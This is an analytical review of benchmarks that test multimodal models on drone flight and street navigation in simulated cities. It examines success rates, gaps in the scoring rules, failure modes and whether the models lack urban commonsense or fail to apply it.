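Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are Large Multimodal Models from Human-Level Spatial Action?*, compared people and 17 models at flying a drone to a described place. The drones started fairly close to the goal, whereas CityNav's agents had to recall where a distant landmark was. People reached the goal in 92.0% of episodes, while the best model, GPT-5.1, reached it in 34.0%.

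### Goals, controls and scoring

The flights take place in EmbodiedCity, the model of a Beijing business district that Gao and colleagues built. Ten volunteers spent more than 500 hours creating 5,037 tasks. One group chose a start and a goal for each task and described the goal without saying how to get there. Professional drone pilots, who had not designed the tasks, then flew each one from the description, and their flights became the reference routes. These routes average 203 metres, and 28% of their actions are vertical, a larger share than in earlier drone benchmarks.

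A typical goal is "the entrance of the red building on the left front". *EmbodiedNav* is a smaller set of 1,089 drone flights over a simulated Beijing district of the same size. Its goals include a balcony on the 20th floor.

At each step, the model sees one picture and up to 30 earlier steps, each with the action it took and its reason. It then chooses one command, which can move the drone 10 metres forward, back, left, right, up or down, turn it by 22.5 degrees, or tilt the camera by 45 degrees.

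A flight succeeds if the drone stops within a set straight-line distance of the goal, measured in three dimensions. Zhao and colleagues also report SPL and the average final distance. The success radius appears in neither their paper nor the dataset card for their published dataset, *EmbodiedNav-Bench*.

The success radius is probably larger than 20 metres, judging by the human results. On routes of 118 to 224 metres, people succeeded 94.6% of the time but finished 31.0 metres from the goal on average. With a 20-metre radius, the 5.4% of flights that failed would have to end at least 224 metres from the goal on average, as far as the longest route in the group. That is unlikely unless people who failed usually flew away from the goal.

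The prompt's list of commands also has no "stop". In the two successful flights that Zhao and colleagues print in full, the model is still planning another move when the record ends, so the software seems to end the flight on arrival, as CityNav's does. This can affect success rates a lot, because a model that has to declare its arrival can reach the target and still fail. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), which required this declaration, small open models succeeded in fewer than half of the episodes in which they reached the target, while the leading closed models succeeded in more than three quarters.

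### A pavilion behind a row of shops

In one printed episode, the goal is "a pavilion inside the residential area ahead". The drone starts in an open plaza, and a row of shops hides the courtyard where the pavilion stands.

GPT-5.1 tilts the camera down and flies forward four times. It climbs 10 metres with trees close beneath it, and can then see over the shops into the courtyard. It continues forward, turns right once, and reaches the pavilion after 21 actions. OpenAI's o4-mini also climbs and reaches the pavilion, but makes more sideways corrections near the end.

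OpenFly, a model trained specifically to fly drones, never climbs and ends up in a dead-end passage between buildings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches the shopfronts, flies indoors and lands by accident.

Gemini-2.5-Flash climbs, detects a glass structure in the courtyard and flies above it. It descends into dense leaves and climbs out, then repeats this until it has descended four times in all, despite having a record of its earlier steps.

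Zhao and colleagues conclude that Gemini reached the pavilion but couldn't judge its vertical clearance or foresee that the leaves would block its view. But Gemini may have been descending onto the wrong roof, in which case a better descent would not have helped. Adding up the recorded moves puts the two successful drones about 14 metres apart and Gemini at least 60 metres from both. GPT-5.1 mistook a glass-roofed structure for the pavilion at roughly the spot where Gemini got stuck. It flew past, turned right to find it again, and then headed for another roofed structure farther on.

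This reconstruction assumes that the drones completed every move, and the printed logs contain at least one copying error. But the reconstruction shows how easily a recognition error can look like a flying error.

### Who set the human score

The pilots who flew the reference routes each had more than 100 hours of real flying experience. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether the same pilots produced the 92.0% human score, how many people took part, how many tasks they attempted or what controls they used.

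The human flights behind the score were probably separate from the reference flights. Dividing the human SPL by the human success rate gives 0.98, but it would give exactly 1 if researchers had scored the reference flights against their own lengths. The same pilots could still have flown both sets, and any pilot repeating a task would have known where the goal was.

Skill and controls can both greatly affect how well people do. In *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025), untrained people searching a simulated city for objects such as cars and fires found 66.7% of them. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) reports that human pilots succeeded 80.8% of the time on AerialVLN, an early benchmark with routes averaging over a kilometre, compared with 5.1% for the best baseline model. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups of people, but these results suggest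 that 92.0% is a high standard.

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the controls directly. In its missions, a drone must do things such as read a number plate or deliver a package. Three people who flew with a keyboard succeeded 84.4% of the time. Two others, given the same still pictures as the models and using the same kind of commands, succeeded 70.0% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 34.8%.

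The choice of controls therefore accounts for about 14 points of a 50-point gap, though with so few people, some of those 14 points could reflect individual skill. If the people in Zhao and colleagues' test flew with a joystick or keyboard, the controls may also explain some of their 58-point lead, but probably not most of it.

### Results by model type and distance

| | Short routes (under 118 m) | Middle | Long routes (over 224 m) | All | Average final distance |
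|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.2% | 94.6% | 86.3% | 92.0% | 34.4 m |
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 52.9% | 30.4% | 18.2% | 34.0% | 107.0 m |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 35.6% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 20.2% | 122.5 m |
| GPT-4.1 (non-reasoning) | 51.5% | 15.2% | 6.3% | 24.3% | 113.0 m |
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 34.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 14.7% | 120.6 m |
| PRPSearcher (agent-based) | 42.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 21.2% | 83.2 m |
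| Uni-NaVid (vision-language-action) | 6.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 154.9 m |
| OpenFly (vision-language-action) | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 146.5 m |
| Random choice | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 149.0 m |

Reasoning models averaged 19.7%, compared with 12.5% for non-reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 do about equally well on short routes, but GPT-5.1 succeeds twice as often on middle routes and almost three times as often on long ones. That fits Zhao and colleagues' view that reasoning helps with planning and correcting mistakes, though GPT-5.1 is also the newer model. Reasoning isn't enough on its own, since GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, beat every reasoning model except GPT-5.1 overall.

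The three agent-based systems use GPT-4o for planning and leave much of the flying to other software, which also receives depth measurements. They averaged 19.1%, about 4 percentage points more than GPT-4o alone.

Vision-language-action models are trained on navigation data and output movements directly. Zhao and colleagues describe them as performing worse than random choice and suspect that they overfit their training data. OpenFly does perform worse than random choice, but Uni-NaVid performs slightly better.

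GPT-5.1 closes 52% of the gap between chance and the human score on short routes, 32% on middle routes and 21% on long ones. Its successful paths are nearly as direct as a person's, with an SPL of 32.0%, or 94% of its success rate.

Zhao and colleagues don't break the scores down by type of goal or by how much climbing a route needs, so readers can't tell whether vertical movement, the benchmark's main novelty, is harder for models than horizontal movement.

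### The turn after which a flight fails

On short routes, which are no longer than 118 metres, GPT-5.1's average final distance from the goal is 60.9 metres. This is hardly better than the 63.9 metres for random choice, even though GPT-5.1 succeeds seven times as often. Its failed flights must therefore end roughly 100 metres from the goal on average, so they usually aren't near misses.

Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern when they plotted distance to the goal against steps. Models often approach the goal until they make one wrong decision, after which the distance keeps growing. The researchers call this point a critical decision bifurcation. After such a decision, GPT-5.1 drifts away more slowly than the weaker models, which the researchers attribute to its reasoning. *SatNav* (2026), a drone benchmark built from satellite images, reports a similar pattern in route-following, where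 one wrong branch or miscounted turn can leave the drone far from its goal.

The idea is useful for finding mistakes, but the curves alone don't prove that one decision caused the failure, because any flight that ends far from its goal has a last point before the distance starts to grow. A better test would replace only the decision at that point with the pilot's choice, then let the model continue. If the model usually succeeded after that change, the decision was critical.

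From the cases they examined, Zhao and colleagues identify four weaknesses:

- Geometric perception: a white billboard is at the upper left of the picture, but the model places it on the right and turns away from it.
- Combining views: the model loses sight of the tallest building after two moves and picks another building as the target.
- Predicting the result of an action: the model knows that it should centre a shop on its right, but flies forward instead of turning.
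- Memory: the target building is now behind the drone, and the model concludes that there is no building below.

They give no counts, so it isn't clear which weakness is most common.

### Four attempts to help

They then tested a remedy for each weakness, apparently with GPT-4o, whose scores match the starting figures:

| | Success | SPL | Average final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.7% | 12.8% | 120.6 m |
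| Software finds the object the model names and steers towards it | 24.2% | 22.9% | 150.7 m |
| Six pictures covering every direction | 25.0% | 16.7% | 118.6 m |
| A preview of what each action would show | 19.0% | 16.7% | 115.9 m |
| A memory that keeps only pictures showing something new | 17.0% | 16.3% | 134.3 m |

The steering software raised success but also increased the average final distance by 30 metres. This is likely because it flies the drone efficiently towards whatever the model names, including the wrong building.

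The preview is the most revealing test because it came from the simulator and was always correct. Showing GPT-4o the next view added only 4 points, which suggests that the model's main problem wasn't an inability to imagine that view. It must often have been unable to tell which view was better, or have needed to plan more than one move ahead.

None of the four remedies brought GPT-4o up to GPT-5.1's unaided score. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing all four together, so it is unclear whether the gains would add up.

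### What altitude changes

A drone can fly over the kind of barrier that stopped an UrbanGround agent halfway across a road, and it sees more from higher up. But objects look smaller from that height, and the drone views them from above, so it sees a shop's roof instead of its sign and door.

In *Alt-UAV*, Ryu, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of flying height matters. Their system builds a 3D map as it flies, and searches from the lowest height with a sufficiently open view. When it spots a possible target, it moves to a position that should give a clear, close view. A VLM then checks whether the object fits the description, but doesn't steer the drone.

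They compared four ways of choosing the search height on 476 simulated flights, with the rest of the system unchanged:

| How the drone chose its search height | Success |
|---|---|
| Stayed at its initial height above the ground | 21.6% |
| A VLM chose to go up 5 m, down 5 m or stay level | 37.8% |
| Flew 5 m above obstacles in its path | 41.4% |
| Calculated the view from the map | 55.0% |

Better height control more than doubled the success rate without adding any knowledge of cities. Letting the VLM choose the height worked better than never climbing, but worse than even the simple rule about obstacles. *SkySearcher* (2026), which also searches from high up and descends only to approach a target, reached 81.3%, compared with 22.5% for the strongest rival system in its tests. Those systems differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to altitude.

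Drones can also fail by reaching the right place at the wrong height. *GRID-UAV* (2026) has a separate failure category for drones that hover within 15 metres of the target horizontally but more than 20 metres above it. This makes the missing radius in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark more important. GPT-5.1 never descended on its way to the pavilion, so it might have failed under a stricter limit.

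### Urban knowledge or spatial control?

Most of the human lead in Zhao and colleagues' test probably comes from perception and spatial control. The model is told the target and often roughly where it is, so it doesn't have to work out what would satisfy a need. The pavilion task requires inferring that a courtyard may lie behind the shops, but GPT-5.1, o4-mini and Gemini all did so. All four weaknesses Zhao and colleagues describe are also about space or memory, though they chose the cases themselves.

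Locating targets in a still image is only part of the problem. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested 22 models on this task and found that performance had a correlation of only 0.46 with progress on the missions. Precise positioning was hard for people as well. People using the models' controls succeeded in 88.9% of missions that asked for information, but in only 46.2% of inspections, which required the drone to finish within 5 metres of a reference position and face the right way. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 48.0% of the information missions and 19.0% of the inspections.

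One direct test is to tell the drone where the goal is and measure how much of the gap remains. Ryu and colleagues came close to this by giving their system the target's rough direction at every step. Success rose from 55.3% to 65.2% in familiar settings, from 67.6% to 70.8% with new kinds of objects, and from 45.1% to 57.8% on new maps. Even with this direction, between 29% and 42% of flights failed.

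## Do models lack urban commonsense or fail to act on it?

When a model receives the request "I am thirsty" and never finds a drink, there are several possible reasons. It may not know that a vending machine in a bus station would do, or it may know this and overlook the machine. It may also lose track of where it is, search the streets badly or stop in the wrong place. Each explanation predicts different results:

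| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know which places meet the need | It answers wrongly when asked in words, and a list of suitable places in the prompt raises its success |
| It doesn't recognise a suitable place in view | It answers correctly in words but fails on still pictures |
| It loses its position | It copes with single pictures but fails when it has to combine views or keep track of turns |
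| It explores badly | It runs out of steps in streets it has already tried, even if the request names the place, and memory helps |
| It stops wrongly | It often reaches the goal but finishes elsewhere, so oracle success is well above success |

More than one explanation can apply to the same episode.

### Asking about needs without the walk

The simplest way to test whether models have urban commonsense would be to ask them in words which places meet a need, without pictures or streets to navigate. Wang and colleagues already have the questions and human answers from their survey on everyday needs, but they don't report any model's answers. Nobody else seems to have published such a test for city places.

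*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 12 agents that answer requests in a map service. The agents generally did what users asked but were weaker on needs that users left unstated. For example, someone who has just arrived by train and asks how to get to a hospital may not have a car. The agent has to infer this from the user's recent activity, so a low score doesn't mean that it lacks general knowledge, such as the fact that cafés sell drinks.

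In *IntentionNav* (2026), an agent in a simulator searches for an object after receiving an implicit request. The benchmark is designed to show where the agent fails between interpreting the request and reaching the object, and the city benchmarks have no equivalent test.

*ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for cities. It uses 2,207 street-view panoramas from around the world, and the model never moves down the street. For the commonsense questions, the model must identify a place that meets a need, such as a convenience store for someone who is thirsty. Single-view questions use one picture, dual-view questions combine street-level entrances with signs higher up, and cross-view questions require the model to compare how accessible places are in different views.

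| | Perception | Commonsense, single view | Commonsense, dual view | Commonsense, cross-view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 55.5% | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 69.1% | 96.3% | 49.4% | 36.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66.4% | 51.8% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.2% | 79.9% | 53.6% | 33.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.0% | 66.0% | 55.8% | 36.8% |
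| Average of all nine models | 71.9% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

Scores fall by almost half from single-view to cross-view questions. If the needs are similar in both, the drop suggests that models have trouble combining views. But comparing accessibility may be harder in itself, so the drop isn't a clean measure of that trouble.

The single-view scores are hard to interpret. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 96%, while two newer Gemini models scored about 52%, and the newer models are unlikely to know less about what shops sell. The scoring method may explain the gap. Software compares the model's answer with a stored label and allows only minor differences in naming, so it may reject a sensible answer that is worded differently. Xue and colleagues report no human scores, so readers can't tell how often a person's answer would also be marked wrong.

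Five of the nine models were also tested in CitySeeker. Of these, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro have the lowest commonsense averages in ERGeoBench but the highest proximity success in CitySeeker, both overall and on abstract needs. Five models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, if the ERGeoBench score measures the knowledge that a search requires, a lack of that knowledge doesn't seem to explain why some models search worse than others.

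### Knowing the city and knowing which way to turn

ERGeoBench also tests how well models can identify where a panorama was taken. Gemini-3-Flash, which could turn, tilt and zoom the view, placed 79% of panoramas within 25 kilometres of the true location but only 23% within one kilometre. It named the right street in 9% of cases. Xue and colleagues describe this ability as strongly correlated with the others they tested, but in the published scores for the nine models, the correlation between single-view localisation and average commonsense is about −0.2.

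Someone looking for a café needs to know which streets they have tried and which way they are facing, but not the name of the city. The spatial questions in ERGeoBench are therefore more relevant. One type asks where an object would be after the viewer turned, for example, 90 degrees to the right. All nine models scored between 10% and 21% on this type. These low scores support the explanation that models lose track of their position, although the benchmark reports neither a human score nor the score expected from guessing.

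Newer models may be better at spatial and commonsense questions. In a supplementary test, GPT-5 averaged 64.9% on all the spatial questions, compared with 43.9% for GPT-4o. On commonsense, GPT-5 averaged 54.0% and GPT-4o 42.4%.

*CityBench* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2024) compared 30 models on eight tasks in 13 cities and found a similar contrast between recognising a city and navigating it. GPT-4o named the city in 86.2% of street-view pictures but succeeded on only 18.0% of navigation routes. The routes came with written directions, so difficulty inferring a need can't explain the failures.

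In CityBench, the models that were best at naming cities weren't the best at following directions. Two models shared the highest navigation score, 26.7%, and one of them, Yi-VL-6B, never named a city correctly. Badly formatted answers were the most common error, though, so its city-naming score may understate its ability. Every navigation score corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 150, so GPT-4o's margin of error is about 6 points.

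Another task removes vision. The model reads the names of nearby roads and chooses which to take, relying on what it knows about the city. Success ranged from 64% to 80%, far higher than on the visual routes. The agents needed only about five or six steps on average and there is no random baseline, so the higher success may reflect an easier task rather than the removal of vision.

Feng and colleagues conclude that advanced models are competitive on urban tasks that require commonsense, but none of their eight tasks tests whether a model can identify which place would meet a need. The closest task is predicting where a person will go next from places they visited before. The best models got this right 15.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a specialised system. The researchers report no human scores, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

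The results from both benchmarks fit those from Hong Kong, where models recognised their surroundings well but almost never reached distant destinations. They show that recognising a street scene isn't enough to navigate, but they don't establish whether the models lack memory, spatial reasoning or knowledge of where places tend to be.

### What memory and hints changed

Changing one thing in the search itself is a better way to separate the explanations. Wang and colleagues did this with eight methods, in three groups, testing five models on a subset of 650 CitySeeker episodes.

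The first group makes the agent retreat. The basic version does this when the agent's average confidence over three steps falls below 0.75. Another does it when the agent's distance to the goal has grown for three steps in a row. The last does it when the agent's confidence is low, then gives the agent a hint about which direction to take.

The second group adds a description of the area to the prompt. GPT-4.1 writes this description from the reference path and the routes that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro took on the same task. One version lists which nodes are connected, and the other gives rough directions and distances between nodes.

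The third group adds memory. In two versions, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and can look up its earlier decisions only in the last attempt. It retrieves records either from neighbouring nodes or from everything within 50 metres. In the simplest version, the agent makes only one attempt, and the prompt includes its positions, actions and reasons from the last three steps.

These methods give the agent very different kinds of information, so the table groups them by what they add:

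| Method | Information from outside the attempt | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | None | 19.9% | 14.2% |
| Go back when confidence is low | None | 21.9% | 15.5% |
| Remember the last three steps | None | 25.4% | 18.9% |
| Retrieve records from neighbouring nodes | Earlier attempts at the task | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| Retrieve records within 50 metres | Earlier attempts at the task | 25.9% | 18.3% |
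| Go back when the goal gets farther away | True distance to the goal | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Go back, then follow a hint | Direction of the shortest path | 23.1% | 17.4% |
| Description of connections | Reference path and other models' routes | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| Description of relative positions | Reference path and other models' routes | 19.6% | 14.4% |
| Four methods combined | Distance, hints, reference path and other models' routes | 27.4% | Not reported |

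(All figures are proximity success. The combination uses retreat based on distance, hints, the description of connections and the last three steps.)

Only the methods that use no outside information are comparable to a person's single attempt. A person who had explored the streets several times, or who was alerted whenever they walked away from their destination, would presumably do better than CitySeeker's participants.

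Remembering the last three steps raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. All five models improved, by 2.9 to 6.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Wang and colleagues don't report a human score for these 650 episodes. If people would also score 30.1% on them, recent memory closes slightly more than half of the gap between Qwen and people, but this is a rough estimate.

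The gain is impressive for such a small change. The model learned nothing new about cafés or restrooms, and it remembered only the last three steps, much less than a person can. The gain supports the view that a good part of the human lead in the main experiment came from giving models no memory.

Averaged over the five models, retrieving records of earlier attempts from neighbouring nodes did no better than remembering the last three steps. One reason may be that most earlier attempts failed, so the records mainly describe unsuccessful routes.

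It is more surprising that the hints helped less than memory, since hints point the agent towards the goal. But an agent receives a hint only after its confidence has dropped, so one that confidently walks the wrong way never gets any. An agent without memory can also repeat its mistake a few steps later. Wang and colleagues don't report how often agents retreated, so it isn't clear how much help they received.

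Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded 178 times with the combined methods, compared with 165 with recent memory alone, but the difference could be chance. Even with information about distance, direction and connections, the model failed in 472 of 650 episodes. Many of these failures probably came from missing a suitable place or stopping wrongly, because better route information can't correct those errors. The map experiment supports this explanation, since success fell even though the model could see the whole planned route.

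The memory trial doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the history includes what the model saw and thought and so may also help it use its own inferences. When GPT-4o searched for a restroom in New York, for example, it might have stopped sooner if it could have read its earlier note about McDonald's. Wang and colleagues don't publish separate results for each type of request, which would show whether memory helps as much with "Please find the nearest bank" as with "I am thirsty".

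None of the eight methods supplies the knowledge that models may lack. A trial could add the accepted places to the prompt, for example "I am thirsty; look for a convenience store, a café or a vending machine". If success on abstract needs then rose while success on named places stayed the same, the model must have lacked that knowledge or failed to recall it. If nothing changed, ignorance of what places offer would be an unlikely explanation.

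### Looking ahead before moving

Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, tested another way to improve movement without adding knowledge about needs. Their system, PreAct-Nav, lets a VLM check a movement before the agent makes it:

1. A trained navigation model proposes a short movement.
2. The VLM compares the proposal with the current view, a record of recent movements and an intermediate aim, such as walking far enough to see the shops on the left.
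3. If it can't decide, it can ask a video model to generate what the agent would see during the movement.
4. It accepts the movement or changes it.
5. After the agent moves, the VLM compares the real view with what it expected and updates the record and the aim.

The main benchmark, UrbanNav, pairs first-person recordings of city routes with descriptions of the view at the destination. The software replays the recordings, so each movement takes the agent to the nearest recorded position, and the episode fails if none is within a metre. An agent succeeds if it finishes within three metres of the goal.

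With Qwen3.8-27B as the VLM, PreAct-Nav raised success from 77.8% to 83.4% on 4,634 episodes from the benchmark's unseen test set. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached 84.2%. On CityWalker, a smaller set of 154 routes with destinations given relative to the agent, it reached 79.2%, compared with 73.4% for the best competing method. The difference is nine routes, which could be chance.

Xie and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Each row of this table keeps everything from the rows above it:

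| UrbanNav, unseen test set | Success | Oracle success | Reached the goal but finished elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation model alone | 77.8% | 84.6% | 6.8% |
| VLM checks each movement | 78.3% | 84.6% | 6.3% |
| Record of recent movements | 78.7% | 84.8% | 6.1% |
| Fixed intermediate aim | 80.8% | 87.7% | 6.8% |
| Aim updated after each movement | 82.4% | 89.9% | 7.5% |
| Predicted video | 83.4% | 90.1% | 6.7% |

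Most of the gain came from having an intermediate aim and keeping it up to date. The video added 1.0 point on top of that, compared with 3.2 points when the VLM had no record or aim, so the two kinds of help seem to overlap. Repeated rounds of criticism without memory or video levelled off at about 78.4%, so more thinking alone achieved little.

The last column helps separate failures to find the goal from failures to stop there. In about 7% of episodes, with or without the full system, the agent reached the goal area but finished somewhere else. PreAct-Nav helped agents reach more goals, so these episodes rose from about 30% of failures to 41% with the full system.

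Showing the agent its recent movements helped much less here than in CitySeeker, perhaps partly because there is less to remember. The video improved success by 3.7 points on routes longer than 20 metres and by 0.3 points on shorter ones. The average gain was 1.0 points, so only about a fifth of the routes can be longer than 20 metres. An agent on a 15-metre route has little opportunity to walk in circles, and because the software replays recordings, the agent can't explore a side street that nobody filmed.

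The results suggest that better planning improves local movement, especially on longer routes. They don't test urban commonsense, because the agent receives a description or the relative position of its destination and never has to infer what would meet a need. The small gain from prediction is consistent with the drone experiment, where even accurate previews helped GPT-4o only a little.

### The case for a real commonsense deficit

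There is a good argument that models don't know enough about cities, although the evidence so far might suggest that they need only memory and better planning. The argument starts from the other half of urban commonsense, knowing where places tend to be.

An agent that knows cafés sell drinks still has to choose between a quiet residential street and an avenue of offices. If it doesn't expect cafés near offices, it will choose badly, and a person labelling its errors may record the mistake as a wrong turn. Strategy and navigation errors, the largest of the three groups in CitySeeker's error analysis, could therefore include many commonsense errors. On this view, poor exploration results partly from a lack of urban commonsense, so it can't be counted as evidence that models have that commonsense.

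The benefit of memory is compatible with this argument, because remembering the last three steps helps an agent stop going in circles whether or not it can tell a promising street from an unpromising one. Even with the most help that Wang and colleagues tried, Qwen2.5-VL-32B failed in 73% of episodes, and a lack of knowledge could explain many of those failures.

ERGeoBench provides some support too. GPT-4o correctly answered 78% of questions about signs but only 55% of single-view questions about needs, and seven of the nine models did worse on single-view commonsense than on perception. If a model can read the signs but still picks the wrong place, poor reasoning about what places offer is a likely cause. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the perception questions are multiple choice or true-or-false, which makes guessing easier.

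GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge that a McDonald's may have a restroom but didn't use it at first, and unused knowledge is of little help to the user. Whether to call that a commonsense deficit is partly a question of definition. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt can bring out knowledge the model already has, as writing down a route did for GPT-4.1 in New York, but can't supply missing knowledge.

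Not knowing what common places offer probably causes few of the stronger models' failures. In CitySeeker, humans outperformed models by no more on requests that required inferring a suitable place than on requests that named one, and recent memory alone produced a large gain. There is much less evidence about whether models know where places tend to be, because navigation scores also depend on memory, perception and stopping.

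Researchers could use CitySeeker's data to test urban commonsense without having a model walk a route. At each junction, they could show the model a picture of every street and ask which one leads to the nearest café. The street graph provides the correct answer, and people could answer from the same pictures. If VLMs matched people at choosing streets but did worse on the walk, much like the McDonald's algorithm that MIT News described, the problem would be in applying commonsense. If VLMs were also worse at choosing streets, but no worse at describing the pictures, that would be good evidence of a commonsense deficit.
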